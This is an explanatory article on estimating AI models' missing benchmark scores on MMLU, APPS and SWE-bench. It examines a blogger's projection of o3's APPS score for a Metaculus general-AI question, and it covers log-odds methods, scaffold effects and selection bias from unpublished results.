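# Projecting AI capability thresholds from benchmark scores such as MMLU, APPS and SWE-bench

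## Benchmarks, thresholds and the question forecasters ask

AI researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some forecasts depend on whether a model reaches a threshold, a score chosen in advance as the mark of a capability, such as 90% on a set of programming problems. Checking a threshold is trivial once the score exists, but the score is often missing because developers choose which tests to run on a new model and may skip the one the forecast depends on. Forecasters then have to estimate it from earlier models' results or from the new model's results on other tests.

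A much-cited forecast of this kind is on Metaculus, a website that collects and combines predictions from the public. It concerns the date of the first "general AI system", and two of its four conditions are scores on the MMLU and APPS benchmarks. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, is not part of the question, but OpenAI and Anthropic have run it on their models, so it is an obvious place to look for clues about APPS.

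### The benchmarks

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, introduced MMLU to measure what a language model has learned from its training text. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered them by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The test proper uses 14,079 of the questions, with at least 100 in each subject. One high school mathematics question asks how many numbers the list 25, 26, ..., 100 contains, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. (The answer is 76, since both ends count.)

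Every MMLU question has four choices, so blind guessing earns 25%. In the original set-up, the prompt contains up to five solved examples from the same subject, followed by the new question, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability. Crowd workers without special training got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at about 89.8% by combining the results of strong human exam-takers with educated guesses where no such results existed. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, averaged 43.9%, but its scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. When scores vary this much between subjects, a threshold that requires a minimum score in every subject is much harder to reach than one that requires the same score on average.

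*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) introduced APPS, a programming benchmark of 10,000 problems from coding websites such as Codeforces and Kattis, with half reserved for testing. The test set has 1,000 introductory problems that a programmer with a year or two of experience could solve, 3,000 interview-level problems like those companies give job applicants, and 1,000 problems at the level of student programming competitions.

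GPT-3 solved only one of the 3,000 interview-level problems. In that problem, two players, Mahmoud and Ehab, take turns subtracting from a whole number n. Mahmoud goes first and may subtract only even numbers, Ehab may subtract only odd ones, and whoever cannot move loses. The program has to read n, which can be as large as a billion, and print the winner. If n is even, Mahmoud subtracts all of it and wins. If n is odd, any move by Mahmoud leaves an odd number, and Ehab subtracts all of that and wins. The program therefore only has to check whether n is even.

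The grader runs each program on a set of test cases, 21 per problem on average. Strict accuracy is the share of problems for which the program passes every case:

strict accuracy = (problems whose program passes all test cases) / (all problems)

The paper also reports a softer measure, the average share of test cases passed, which can be much higher than strict accuracy. GPT-Neo, an open model of the time, passed 14.7% of the test cases on introductory problems but had a strict accuracy of only 3.9%. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. "Top-1" means that the model submits one program, while "top-5" means that it submits five and only the best counts. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, scored 4.14% on introductory problems with one attempt, 9.65% with five and 25% with a thousand. An APPS score is therefore close to useless for judging a threshold unless the number of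 attempts is known.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) observed in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* that Codex often found a correct solution that ran too slowly to pass. Some APPS test cases are also faulty, so a correct program can fail. The highest top-1 strict accuracy that Hendrycks and colleagues measured among their own models at interview level was 0.70%.

SWE-bench is closer to the work programmers do every day. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, where many programmers share code. Users there file "issues" (bug reports or feature requests), and programmers respond with proposed changes to the code. The researchers started with about 90,000 proposed changes from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 2,294 that resolved an issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

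The model receives the text of the issue and the project's code, 438,000 lines on average, and has to produce an edit. The human solutions are about 33 lines. To grade the edit, the benchmark's software applies it and runs the tests. The issue counts as resolved if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. The score is the share of issues resolved. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96%.

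Some of SWE-bench's difficulty was unfair, because some issues were too vague to solve and some tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. OpenAI discarded any task in which at least one reviewer found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of them, and drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. One of these tasks is to fix kernS, a function in the Python algebra library SymPy that crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1). The deciding test calls kernS on that expression and checks that the result is correct.

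A SWE-bench score measures a model together with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, prompts and repeated steps. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier 300-task subset, OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. To compare models on equal terms, the maintainers of SWE-bench also run them all in the same minimal scaffold. The set of tasks can vary too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results on 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI has since stopped using the benchmark because of faults in the remaining tasks, as *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains.

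### The Metaculus question

The forecaster Matthew Barnett (2020) opened *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Metaculus on 23 August 2020. The MMLU paper came out a month later and the APPS paper the following May, so the conditions that use them must be later additions. The prediction-market site Manifold Markets, in its copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised*, preserves a fuller, older wording with these four conditions:

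1. **Turing test.** The system reliably passes a two-hour conversation test in text, images and audio. The test is "adversarial": the human judges ask hard questions chosen to expose the machine. One demonstration is enough if Metaculus' administrators consider the test well designed.
2. **Robotics.** With suitable hardware and written instructions, the system assembles a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a racing car, or something equivalent. The result has to be "satisfactory", a word that leaves a good deal to the judges.
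3. **MMLU.** The system scores at least 75% in every subject and at least 90% on average.
4. **APPS.** The system reaches at least 90% top-1 strict accuracy on the interview-level problems.

A single system has to meet all four requirements. The question requires a "unified" system, not a bundle of specialist programs. The system should, for example, be able to explain its reasoning on an MMLU question or describe what it is doing while it builds the car. This makes forecasting harder. If one company's model has the best coding score and another company's robot builds the Ferrari, neither result resolves the question. The forecaster has to predict the APPS score of a system that can also meet the other three requirements.

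Metaculus has since relaxed the MMLU condition. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, which captured the page on 26 February 2026, shows only the 90% average, without the earlier 75% minimum for every subject. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, captured on 15 March, has the same text. Older forecasts and commentary may refer to the stricter version. The 90% average is still demanding, because it is right at the estimated expert level and some of MMLU's official answers are wrong.

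The question can resolve in three ways, and whichever comes first decides it:

- Somebody directly demonstrates a system that meets all the conditions.
- The developers make a confident and credible statement that their system can meet them.
- A committee of the question's author and two AI experts, whom the author picks, decides by majority vote.

The last two routes make projection worthwhile. Neither explicitly requires a published APPS score, so a developer or a committee could settle the question on indirect evidence. The question also resolves retroactively, to the day the public first learned of the system and its capabilities, so a model already on the market could turn out to qualify.

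The latest community median on Metaculus is 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. This reading was taken after 10 November 2026, the date of an article listed on the page. The median has shifted considerably. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports a median of October 2031 in 2023, down from mid-2057 a year earlier. By February 2025 the median was 4 April 2030. It moved later, to October 2033, by October 2025, then returned during 2026 to almost exactly its February 2025 date. The forecast also has a wide spread. At a reading between May and October 2026, when the median was 8 November 2030, the middle half of the forecast ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

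### Projecting a missing score

Raw percentages are awkward to extrapolate because they stop at 0 and 100. A model at 50% can gain 30 points and a model at 90% cannot, so a steady improvement in ability shows up as a curve that flattens near the top. Forecasters often convert scores to log-odds first:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the success rate as a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% is about 1, 88% is about 2 and 95% is about 3. A rise from 50% to 73% (23 points) and a rise from 88% to 95% (7 points) therefore both add about 1 to the log-odds, which multiplies the ratio of successes to failures by roughly 2.7. The 90% thresholds in the Metaculus question have log-odds of about 2.2.

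The conversion to log-odds treats 0% as the floor, although random guessing averages 25% on MMLU. It also treats 100% as reachable, although wrong answers or broken tests in a benchmark lower the score ceiling, which is the most a correct solver can get. Close to that ceiling, a straight line in log-odds will overestimate scores.

The simplest projection plots the best score at each date and extends the line. Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the best MMLU score at different dates in *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*. For one of the dates, their median was 86.6%, with the middle half of the forecast between 85.6% and 87.9%, and the result was 86.4%. Predicting when a score will cross a threshold is more sensitive to error. If the record rises by 3 points a year, an error of 2 points in the line shifts the crossing by eight months. A trend in records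 also describes only the best model at each date, which may not be the model in question.

Forecasters can estimate a model's score on one benchmark from its score on another if an anchor model has scores on both. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with the best scaffold OpenAI tried, resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Suppose another model scores 60% on the original and nobody has run it on Verified. GPT-4o's score roughly doubled, but doubling 60% would give 120%, which is impossible. The conversion therefore uses log-odds, in which GPT-4o's two scores differ by 0.96. Adding that to the log-odds of 60%, which is 0.41, gives 1.37, or about 80%.

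The 80% figure holds only if the gap stays the same for a stronger model, and it probably does not. Some tasks in the original set are close to impossible for any solver, so a model that scores 60% there may already be near the highest achievable score. In that case, its Verified score would be well above 80%. Comparing several anchor models at different levels of ability might reveal this, but a single anchor cannot.

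Developers often build a family of models of increasing size. A forecaster can fit a curve to the scores of the small models and use it to predict the score of a large one before anyone has tested it. The MMLU paper contains one family where this works and one where it fails. UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, scored about 29.3% with 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a common measure of its size) and 43.7% with 3 billion. A straight line through those two points, with the log-odds of the score plotted against the logarithm of size, predicts 48.9% at 11 billion, which is the score Hendrycks and colleagues measured. A match that exact from two points is partly luck, but the scores were rising steadily.

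The MMLU scores of GPT-3's three smaller versions did not predict the score of the largest. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, which is no better than guessing. Any curve fitted to those scores is flat and predicts about 26% for the 175-billion-parameter version, which scored 43.9%.

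## Estimating o3's APPS score from GPT-4

In February 2025 Alvin Ånestrand, who writes a blog about forecasting AI, estimated o3's APPS score using a single anchor model, GPT-4, to judge how close AI was to meeting the Metaculus conditions. OpenAI had announced o3 two months earlier as a reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. It had resolved 71.7% of SWE-bench Verified but had no published APPS score. The older GPT-4 had scored 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified and 22% on APPS.

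Ånestrand estimated from these three numbers that o3 would score above 50% on APPS. Ånestrand also concluded that robotics was probably the limiting condition in the Metaculus question, as long as APPS did not contain too many errors.

### The case for the estimate

Both benchmarks require working Python code and give no credit for partial solutions, so a model that gets much better at one should get better at the other. GPT-4 also scored almost the same on both, which suggests they were about equally hard for a model of its ability. If they are also equally hard for o3, it would score about 71% on APPS. Ånestrand's figure of 50% is much more cautious and allows for slower improvement on APPS.

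The conclusion about robotics needs more support, because a score of 50% is far below the APPS threshold of 90%. The best argument for it is the speed of progress. The SWE-bench Verified score more than tripled between GPT-4 and o3, while Ånestrand saw robotics lagging behind. Even if o3 fell short of 90%, a later model could well pass APPS before any robot assembled the Ferrari. By this argument, Ånestrand needed only a reason to think that coding would reach its threshold first, not a precise APPS score for o3.

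### The calculation in log-odds

GPT-4's 22.4% on SWE-bench Verified has log-odds of −1.24 and o3's 71.7% has log-odds of 0.93, so the step between them is 2.17. GPT-4's 22% on APPS has log-odds of −1.27. The missing quantity is the rate r, the log-odds a model gains on APPS for each unit it gains on SWE-bench Verified:

log-odds of o3 on APPS = −1.27 + r × 2.17

If the two benchmarks move equally, r is 1 and o3 scores about 71% on APPS. If r is 0.5, o3 scores 46%, and if r is 1.5, it scores 88%. To pass 50%, o3 needs an r of about 0.58, and to pass 90%, it needs about 1.6.

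GPT-4's two scores give no information about r. They fix only the line's starting point, and a line of any slope can pass through a single point. Ånestrand's estimate therefore depends on an unstated assumption that r is at least 0.58. Measuring r requires at least one more model tested on both benchmarks in the same way.

There are reasons to expect a rate below 1. A model working on a SWE-bench task has to find the relevant files in a large project, run code and recover from its own mistakes. Anthropic noted in an account of its scaffold for the benchmark that many successful runs took hundreds of turns. A model can gain many points on SWE-bench by becoming much more persistent, without getting better at inventing an algorithm for a short puzzle.

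But o3 is a reasoning model, and reasoning models do especially well on self-contained puzzles, which would push the rate up. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists CodeContests scores of 23.0% for OpenAI's small conventional model, gpt-4o-mini, and 48.5% for its small reasoning model, o1-mini. CodeContests is a benchmark of programming-contest problems. Neither argument gives a number for r.

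### Where the 22% comes from

*MapCoder* (Islam, Ali and Parvez, 2024) reports a score of 22.0% on APPS for a version of GPT-4 Turbo run inside a scaffold that calls the model many times per problem. The scaffold first prompts the model to write three similar problems with solutions. The model then drafts a plan from each example and rates its confidence in each plan. It turns the highest-rated plan into a program, which the scaffold tests against the sample inputs and outputs in the problem statement. If the program fails, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it before moving on to the next plan.

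The result counts as top-1 because only the final program goes to the hidden tests, but producing that program takes an average of 19 calls to the model and about 32,000 tokens (short chunks of text) per problem. The same model scored 12.7% with one plain prompt, which used about 800 tokens.

Starting from 12.7% lowers the equal-rate estimate for o3 from 71% to 56%, and passing 50% then requires a rate of about 0.89. Neither starting point is clearly better. A reasoning model does some of MapCoder's planning and checking by itself, so o3 with a plain prompt may be closer to GPT-4 with MapCoder than to GPT-4 without it.

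Islam and colleagues also used a small sample of 150 APPS problems, of which GPT-4 in MapCoder solved 33. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 15% to 29% for GPT-4's score, which at an equal rate puts o3 between 61% and 78%.

The 150 problems cover all three APPS difficulty levels, whereas the Metaculus threshold counts only interview-level problems. GPT-4's interview-level score could be higher or lower than 22%, depending on the mix of difficulty levels. OpenCodePapers' *Code Generation on APPS*, an archive of published results, has a wrong breakdown for MapCoder with GPT-4. It lists 1.30% on introductory problems, 0.70% at interview level and 0% at competition level, and no weighting of those scores can produce 22%. The 0.70% is also the best interview-level score that Hendrycks and colleagues measured among their own models in 2021, so somebody probably copied the wrong row.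 The archive also labels the problem set "cherrypicked", so the 150 problems may not be a random sample.

GPT-4's 22.4% on SWE-bench probably comes from SWE-agent, a scaffold that gives a model simple commands for viewing, searching and editing files, while OpenAI tested o3 in its own set-up. Part of the 2.17 step in log-odds from GPT-4 to o3, possibly a large part, may therefore be due to a better scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, changing the scaffold raised GPT-4's score from 2.7% to 28.3%, which added about 2.7 to its log-odds, more than the whole step from GPT-4 to o3.

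### Claude 3 Opus as an anchor

Ånestrand could have used a different anchor. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) gives APPS scores for three models released that March: 70.2% for Opus, the largest, 55.9% for Sonnet, and 54.8% for Haiku, the smallest. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, published in October 2024, adds a SWE-bench Verified score of 22.2% for Opus. Opus therefore scores almost the same as GPT-4 on SWE-bench Verified but 48 points higher on APPS.

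Starting from Opus instead of GPT-4 gives a much higher projection. Opus's APPS score has log-odds of 0.86, and the step from Opus to o3 on SWE-bench Verified is 2.18. If log-odds on APPS rise at the same rate as on SWE-bench Verified, o3 scores about 95% on APPS. At half that rate it scores 88%, and at 0.61 times that rate it reaches 90%. Even with no improvement over Opus, o3 would score 70%, well above Ånestrand's 50%. Opus's APPS score is 2.12 higher than GPT-4's in log-odds, so the choice of starting model moves the estimate about as far as the entire improvement from GPT-4 to o3.

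The Claude models also provide a first measurement of r, about 0.51. Haiku resolved 7.2% of SWE-bench Verified, so the log-odds rose by 1.30 on that benchmark between Haiku and Opus, compared with 0.66 on APPS. Starting from GPT-4's 22%, this rate puts o3 at 46% on APPS, just below Ånestrand's estimate. Starting from Opus's score, it puts o3 at 88%.

Two models are too few to show whether the relationship is a straight line. Claude 3 Sonnet would have been a useful check, but the addendum's table has no SWE-bench Verified score for it. The table does include an internal Anthropic coding test, on which Haiku solved 17% of the problems, Sonnet 21% and Opus 38%. For each unit increase in log-odds on that test, APPS log-odds rose by 0.17 between Haiku and Sonnet and by 0.74 between Sonnet and Opus. The rate therefore varied fourfold within one family of models, although the Haiku-to-Sonnet figure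 is based on a gap of about one point on APPS.

Opus was probably not 48 points better than GPT-4 at the same problems. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, Islam and colleagues measured 80.1% for GPT-4 with a plain prompt, between the 84.9% Anthropic measured for Opus and the 75.9% it measured for Haiku. But on APPS, GPT-4 scored 12.7% with a plain prompt, while Haiku scored 54.8%.

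A difference in how the two groups ran APPS is a much more likely explanation. Anthropic's results table labels its APPS scores only as "Python coding tasks" and "0-shot" (no solved examples in the prompt). Those labels don't specify which difficulty levels Anthropic used or whether a program had to pass every test case. If the 70.2% covers only introductory problems, or is the average share of test cases passed, it is much too high a starting point for a threshold based on strict accuracy at interview level. Contamination could also have raised the score, since APPS took its problems from public websites.

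### Anchors with interview-level scores

Some results match the difficulty level in the Metaculus question. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* lists GPT-4 with CodeChain at 71.1% on introductory problems, 55.0% on interview-level problems and 23.3% on competition problems. CodeChain is a scaffold that builds programs from reusable parts and revises them. It came out in October 2023, a month before the GPT-4 version that Islam and colleagues used, so the older GPT-4 has a much higher score. Again, the choice of problems and the test set-up probably explain more of the gap than the difference between the models.

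With a plain prompt, GPT-4o solved 43.5% of interview-level problems, according to *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (2026). LPW, a scaffold in which the model verifies its plan step by step and prints intermediate values to find bugs, raised that to 65.2%. The paper's own scaffold reached 77.5%.

In *SEMAG*, Peng, Hou and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o scored 80.4% on interview-level problems. Their method starts with a single attempt and adds steps only when the program fails the sample tests. It first adds a plan, then repeated debugging, and finally a debate between several copies of the model about what to try next. In a sample of 139 APPS problems from all three levels, 57 reached the debate. GPT-4o's interview-level score thus ranges over 37 points with no change to the model.

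OpenAI measured GPT-4o at 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified, so the step from GPT-4o to o3 is 1.63. The table shows the same calculation for each anchor.

| Anchor and set-up | APPS level | APPS score | o3 at half rate | o3 at equal rate | Rate needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | Mixed | 12.7% | 30% | 56% | 1.90 |
| GPT-4, MapCoder | Mixed | 22.0% | 46% | 71% | 1.59 |
| GPT-4, CodeChain | Interview | 55.0% | 78% | 91% | 0.92 |
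| GPT-4o, plain prompt | Interview | 43.5% | 63% | 80% | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o, LPW | Interview | 65.2% | 81% | 91% | 0.96 |
| GPT-4o, SEMAG | Interview | 80.4% | 90% | 95% | 0.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Unspecified | 70.2% | 88% | 95% | 0.61 |

At an equal rate, the estimates run from 56% to 95%, so all are above 50% but only some are above 90%. Even the interview-level rows fall on both sides of the 90% threshold, mainly because of the scaffold. A forecaster who starts from GPT-4o in SEMAG estimates o3's score in a similar scaffold. The Metaculus question, in the wording preserved on Manifold, does not limit the scaffold.

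Measuring r by pairing models from different papers can give badly wrong results, as GPT-4 and GPT-4o show. Islam and colleagues report 12.7% on APPS for GPT-4, and Peng and colleagues report 47.5% for GPT-4o, both with a plain prompt on mixed levels. On SWE-bench Verified, the two models score 22.4% and 33.2%. These scores imply a rate of about 3.4, nearly seven times the rate from the Claude models, and would put o3 above 99% on APPS. Most of the apparent progress on APPS must come from differences between the two samples of problems or the two graders. Fitting many models at once can average out some of this noise, but only if the scores are comparable.

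### Whether the estimate held

No APPS score seems to have been published for o3 or a comparable reasoning model. Developers had largely moved on to other coding benchmarks by the time these models appeared. Of two sites that compile benchmark results, OpenCodePapers lists no reasoning model for APPS, and Wizwand lists a best top-1 score of 91.2%. Wizwand's summary table gives neither the model nor the difficulty level for that score, so it can't be used to establish o3's performance.

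Ånestrand's estimate of more than 50% was still almost certainly right. OpenCodePapers dates the LPW result to 21 November 2024, about three months before Ånestrand wrote. In that result, GPT-4o, a much weaker programmer than o3, solved 65.2% of a sample of interview-level problems. Anyone who knew of it could have put o3 above 50%, at least in a similar scaffold, without projecting from SWE-bench. The 22% that Ånestrand used was a poor measure of what even existing models could do with good elicitation.

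The 90% threshold is harder to judge. The closest evidence is from Codeforces, which supplied some of the APPS problems. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI reports how o3 did on Codeforces contests it had not seen in training. For a December 2023 contest, o3 wrote 1,162 programs per problem, and the share that were correct is a good estimate of its top-1 score on that problem. On the four problems that Codeforces rated between 800 and 1900 for difficulty, 92% to 99% of o3's programs were correct, averaging about 95%. The share was 5% on a problem rated 2200, 60% on one rated 2400, and zero on one rated 2500.

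If most interview-level APPS problems are as easy as those first four, o3 would have scored close to 90% or higher, but this is a guess based on half of one contest. A modest share of harder problems would pull o3 below the threshold, since its success rate falls steeply as problems get harder.

The exact rate matters less for later models. By 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified in tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Starting from GPT-4's 22% on APPS, a rate of 0.73 is enough to put Opus 5 above 90%, compared with 1.6 for o3. Starting from Claude 3 Opus, 0.28 is enough. The choice of starting model still matters at the rate of 0.51 measured on the Claude models, which puts Opus 5 below 90% when starting from GPT-4 (76%) but above it when starting from Claude 3 Opus (96%).

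For models this strong, Ånestrand's proviso about errors in APPS may matter more than any of these rates. If faulty tests cap interview-level scores below 90%, even a model that solves every problem will fail the condition.

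## APPS scores that were never published

Ånestrand had to estimate o3's APPS score because recent scores are lacking. The same lack of scores has delayed Metaculus questions that depend on APPS alone, including a group on the introductory problems and a separate question on the competition-level ones.

### The Metaculus questions

A Metaculus question group that opened in August 2022 asks for the best top-1 score on APPS's introductory problems in each year from 2022 to 2025. The question for one year resolved at 7.08%, against a median forecast of 11.9%, with the middle half of forecasts between 6.5% and 19.5%. The question for another year resolved at 54.5%, against a median of 42.5%, with the middle half between 32.9% and 54.6%. Only six people forecast on the question with the lower result and seven on the other, so neither median is strong evidence.

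The two questions are almost certainly those for 2022 and 2023, because their results match scores in papers from those years. *CodeRL* (2022) reports a top-1 score of exactly 7.08% for a small model trained partly by trial and error. *CodeChain* (Le, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 54.50% for GPT-3.5 in its scaffold.

Both results look too low. *CodeT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 27.2% of the introductory problems with a single attempt. The paper's own method raised that to 34.6%. It has the model write 50 programs and a set of test cases for each problem, then submits a program from the group whose members agree best with the tests and with each other. Le and colleagues added the same selection method to their scaffold and reached 62.7% with GPT-3.5.

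If the question rules allowed these scores, the true result was above the middle half of forecasts in both years. The 2022 forecast seems to have been about 5 points too high, but it was 15 points too low if the result was 27.2%.

Overlooking a score also distorts later projections. On the official results, the log-odds rose by 2.75 between 2022 and 2023, and a second rise of that size gives 95% for 2024. If the 2022 score is 27.2% instead, the rise is 1.17 and the projection is 79%. The best 2024 score on Papers With Code 2, a site that republishes results from the Papers with Code archive, is 87.2%, about halfway between the two projections. GPT-4o achieved it in the LPW scaffold.

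The archive would also have been unreliable for resolving the questions. It includes the CodeChain paper's 26.29% score for WizardCoder, a weaker model, but omits the paper's 54.5% score for GPT-3.5, which would rank third.

In March 2025 the forecast for 2025 was 91.6%, according to the list of related questions on Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021). That is only 4.4 points above GPT-4o's score with LPW, so a stronger 2025 model in the same scaffold would probably have reached it. The question group closed on 29 September 2025 and should have resolved by the end of that year, but it was still unresolved in June 2026.

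Metaculus had less trouble resolving questions about MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, while developers still reported scores on it. Matthew Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved on its closing date, 1 January 2025, at 94.8% against a forecast of 95%. Then MATH questions began to miss their resolution dates too. *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) was due to resolve in August 2025 and had still not resolved in October.

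The Metaculus question on competition-level problems is about when an AI will solve over 80% of them on its first try. The median forecast was 28 February 2027 in February 2025, 5 April 2027 in July, and 26 May 2027 in November, the latest reading, when the interquartile range ran from September 2025 to February 2030. The median moved three months later during a year of rapid AI progress in programming.

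Published APPS scores gave forecasters little reason to expect an early date. The best competition-level result in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, a survey from June 2025, is 23.3%, for GPT-4 in CodeChain. Even that is shaky, because Le and colleagues tested GPT-4 on only 20 APPS problems. (The 55.0% interview-level score used earlier as an anchor for o3 comes from the same 20 problems.)

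*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) estimated that AlphaCode would place in the top 54.3% of participants, on average, in ten Codeforces programming contests. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that its reasoning models had solved all 12 problems of the International Collegiate Programming Contest world finals, 11 of them with the first program submitted. These problems are at least as hard as most of the competition-level problems in APPS. Twelve problems are a small sample, and OpenAI could use far more computing power on each than an ordinary user would. Still, a system that strong would probably score above 80% on APPS unless faulty tests rejected its correct solutions.

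Two things likely kept the median from moving earlier. The number of forecasters rose only from 139 to 141 between February and November, so many of the predictions may have been old. And anyone who did update had to predict when somebody would publish an APPS score, rather than when a model could achieve one.

### Why scores go missing

Developers drop a benchmark when it no longer distinguishes between their newest models or when customers care more about another one. The newest OpenAI model in the APPS table of the June 2025 survey is GPT-4, which was then more than two years old. OpenAI has since also dropped SWE-bench Verified, one of the benchmarks that replaced APPS.

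Outside testers could produce the missing scores, and a simple run would cost little. GPT-4 used about 800 tokens per problem with a plain prompt and 32,000 with the MapCoder scaffold. Running all 3,000 interview-level problems would therefore take 2.4 million tokens with the plain prompt and 96 million with the scaffold. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the plain run costs $24 and the scaffolded run $960. Reasoning models can use many more tokens than GPT-4 did with a plain prompt, and a careful tester would repeat the run, but a small research group could still afford it.

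Access can be a harder limit than money, since outsiders can't test a model until the company lets them use it. OpenAI had not yet released the full o3 when Ånestrand made the estimate in February 2025. Old benchmarks also need maintenance. Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-to-run tests from the UK's AI Security Institute. In September 2025, its *APPS* entry carried a warning that a new version of a standard software package could no longer load the APPS problems, so the maintainers had to keep using an older version.

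Developers also choose which results to show. In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected scores that developers had reported in their model releases, keeping those with a documented source and test settings. The 5,371 scores filled only 10.3% of a grid of 354 model configurations by 148 benchmarks. They compared these with results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself, which filled 64.2% of a grid of 605 configurations by 14 benchmarks.

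A published score can rarely be checked against a second one. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 results from leaderboards, testing software and direct contributions, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the model and benchmark pairs with any result, only one party had reported it. Of the 181 cases the study found in which several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 (51.9%) had scores that differed by more than its 5% threshold.

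These counts show that most scores are missing, but not that developers hide the bad ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers some evidence against systematic hiding. It estimates models' capabilities separately on two sets of benchmarks: nine for which a leading developer had published at least one score, and ten for which none had. If developers reported mainly flattering results, or trained their models to do well on the tests they report, models should look stronger on the first set. They did, but by only 0.12 units on the study's capability scale, a difference that was not statistically significant.

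However, the comparison would miss some kinds of selection. If a company usually reports a benchmark but leaves it out for one disappointing model, the average would hardly change. The comparison also can't detect when a company skips a test because its model would get nearly everything right.

### How missing scores bias a trend

The effect of a missing score depends on why it is missing. Suppose five models released in the same year would score 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% on a benchmark, but two of the scores are never published.

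| Missing scores | Average of published scores | Best published score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 90% |
| Two at random | 70% on average | 85% on average |
| The two lowest | 80% | 90% |
| The two highest | 60% | 70% |

Random gaps are unrelated to the scores, so they make the average less certain without biasing it. But they lower the record, because the best of three models is usually worse than the best of five. A forecaster who follows records will therefore tend to date a threshold too late, even if nobody withheld scores on purpose.

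Withholding poor APPS scores raises the average published score but doesn't change the highest one. If developers withhold scores mainly when they are poor, an estimate for a model with no published score will be too high if it is based on the published scores of similar models.

When developers stop reporting a test because it has become too easy, the strongest models are missing from the record, the top score stops rising, and capability seems to have levelled off. This is the most likely explanation for APPS, where the published record ends with GPT-4o even though later models were winning programming contests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a missing score does not show that a model lacks the capability. It doesn't show that the model has the capability either, so a forecaster needs other evidence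 to decide why the score is missing.

Economists have a standard correction for samples in which whether a result appears depends on the result itself. It models the score and the chance of reporting together. In a simple form, for models that are otherwise alike:

average reported score = average score of all models + ρ × σ × λ

Here σ is the spread of the scores and ρ is the correlation between the score and the unmeasured reasons for reporting it. The correlation ρ is positive if good results are more likely to be published and negative if developers skip tests that are easy for their best models. The factor λ grows as reporting gets rarer, from about 0.80 if half the models have scores to 1.75 if a tenth do. With a spread of 10 points and a ρ of 0.5, the published average is 4 points too high in the first case and nearly 9 in the second. The second case is plausible, since developers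 filled about a tenth of the grid in Lin and Lin's collection.

In practice, ρ is very hard to estimate. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, applied the correction to results from the Papers with Code archive. In 8 of 13 attempts, the estimate of ρ reached its limit of +1 or −1, which suggests that the method had failed. The other estimates differed even in sign. Howe got 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition benchmarks, which suggests that good results were more likely to appear, but −0.90 for machine translation.

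Reliably correcting for unpublished scores requires a variable that affects whether a score is published but not how high it is. Howe suggests using the page limits of conferences and journals, which can force researchers to cut results. Without such information, a forecaster is safer giving a range that covers both kinds of selection than applying a precise correction.

### Wrong programs that pass and correct ones that fail

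Even a published APPS score can be misleading, because the test cases miss some mistakes. Li and colleagues had a model with about a billion parameters write 10,000 programs for each APPS problem. They then picked 50 problems the model had apparently solved and checked one passing program for each by hand. Of these programs, 60% were wrong and another 10% were correct but too slow, so 70% should have failed.

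The 60% figure comes from 50 programs, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 46% to 74%. Discounting every APPS score by 60% would also be a mistake. A weak model with 10,000 attempts at a problem has many chances to produce a wrong program that happens to pass. Li and colleagues note that fewer attempts tend to lower the rate. A strong model submitting a single program should pass by luck far less often.

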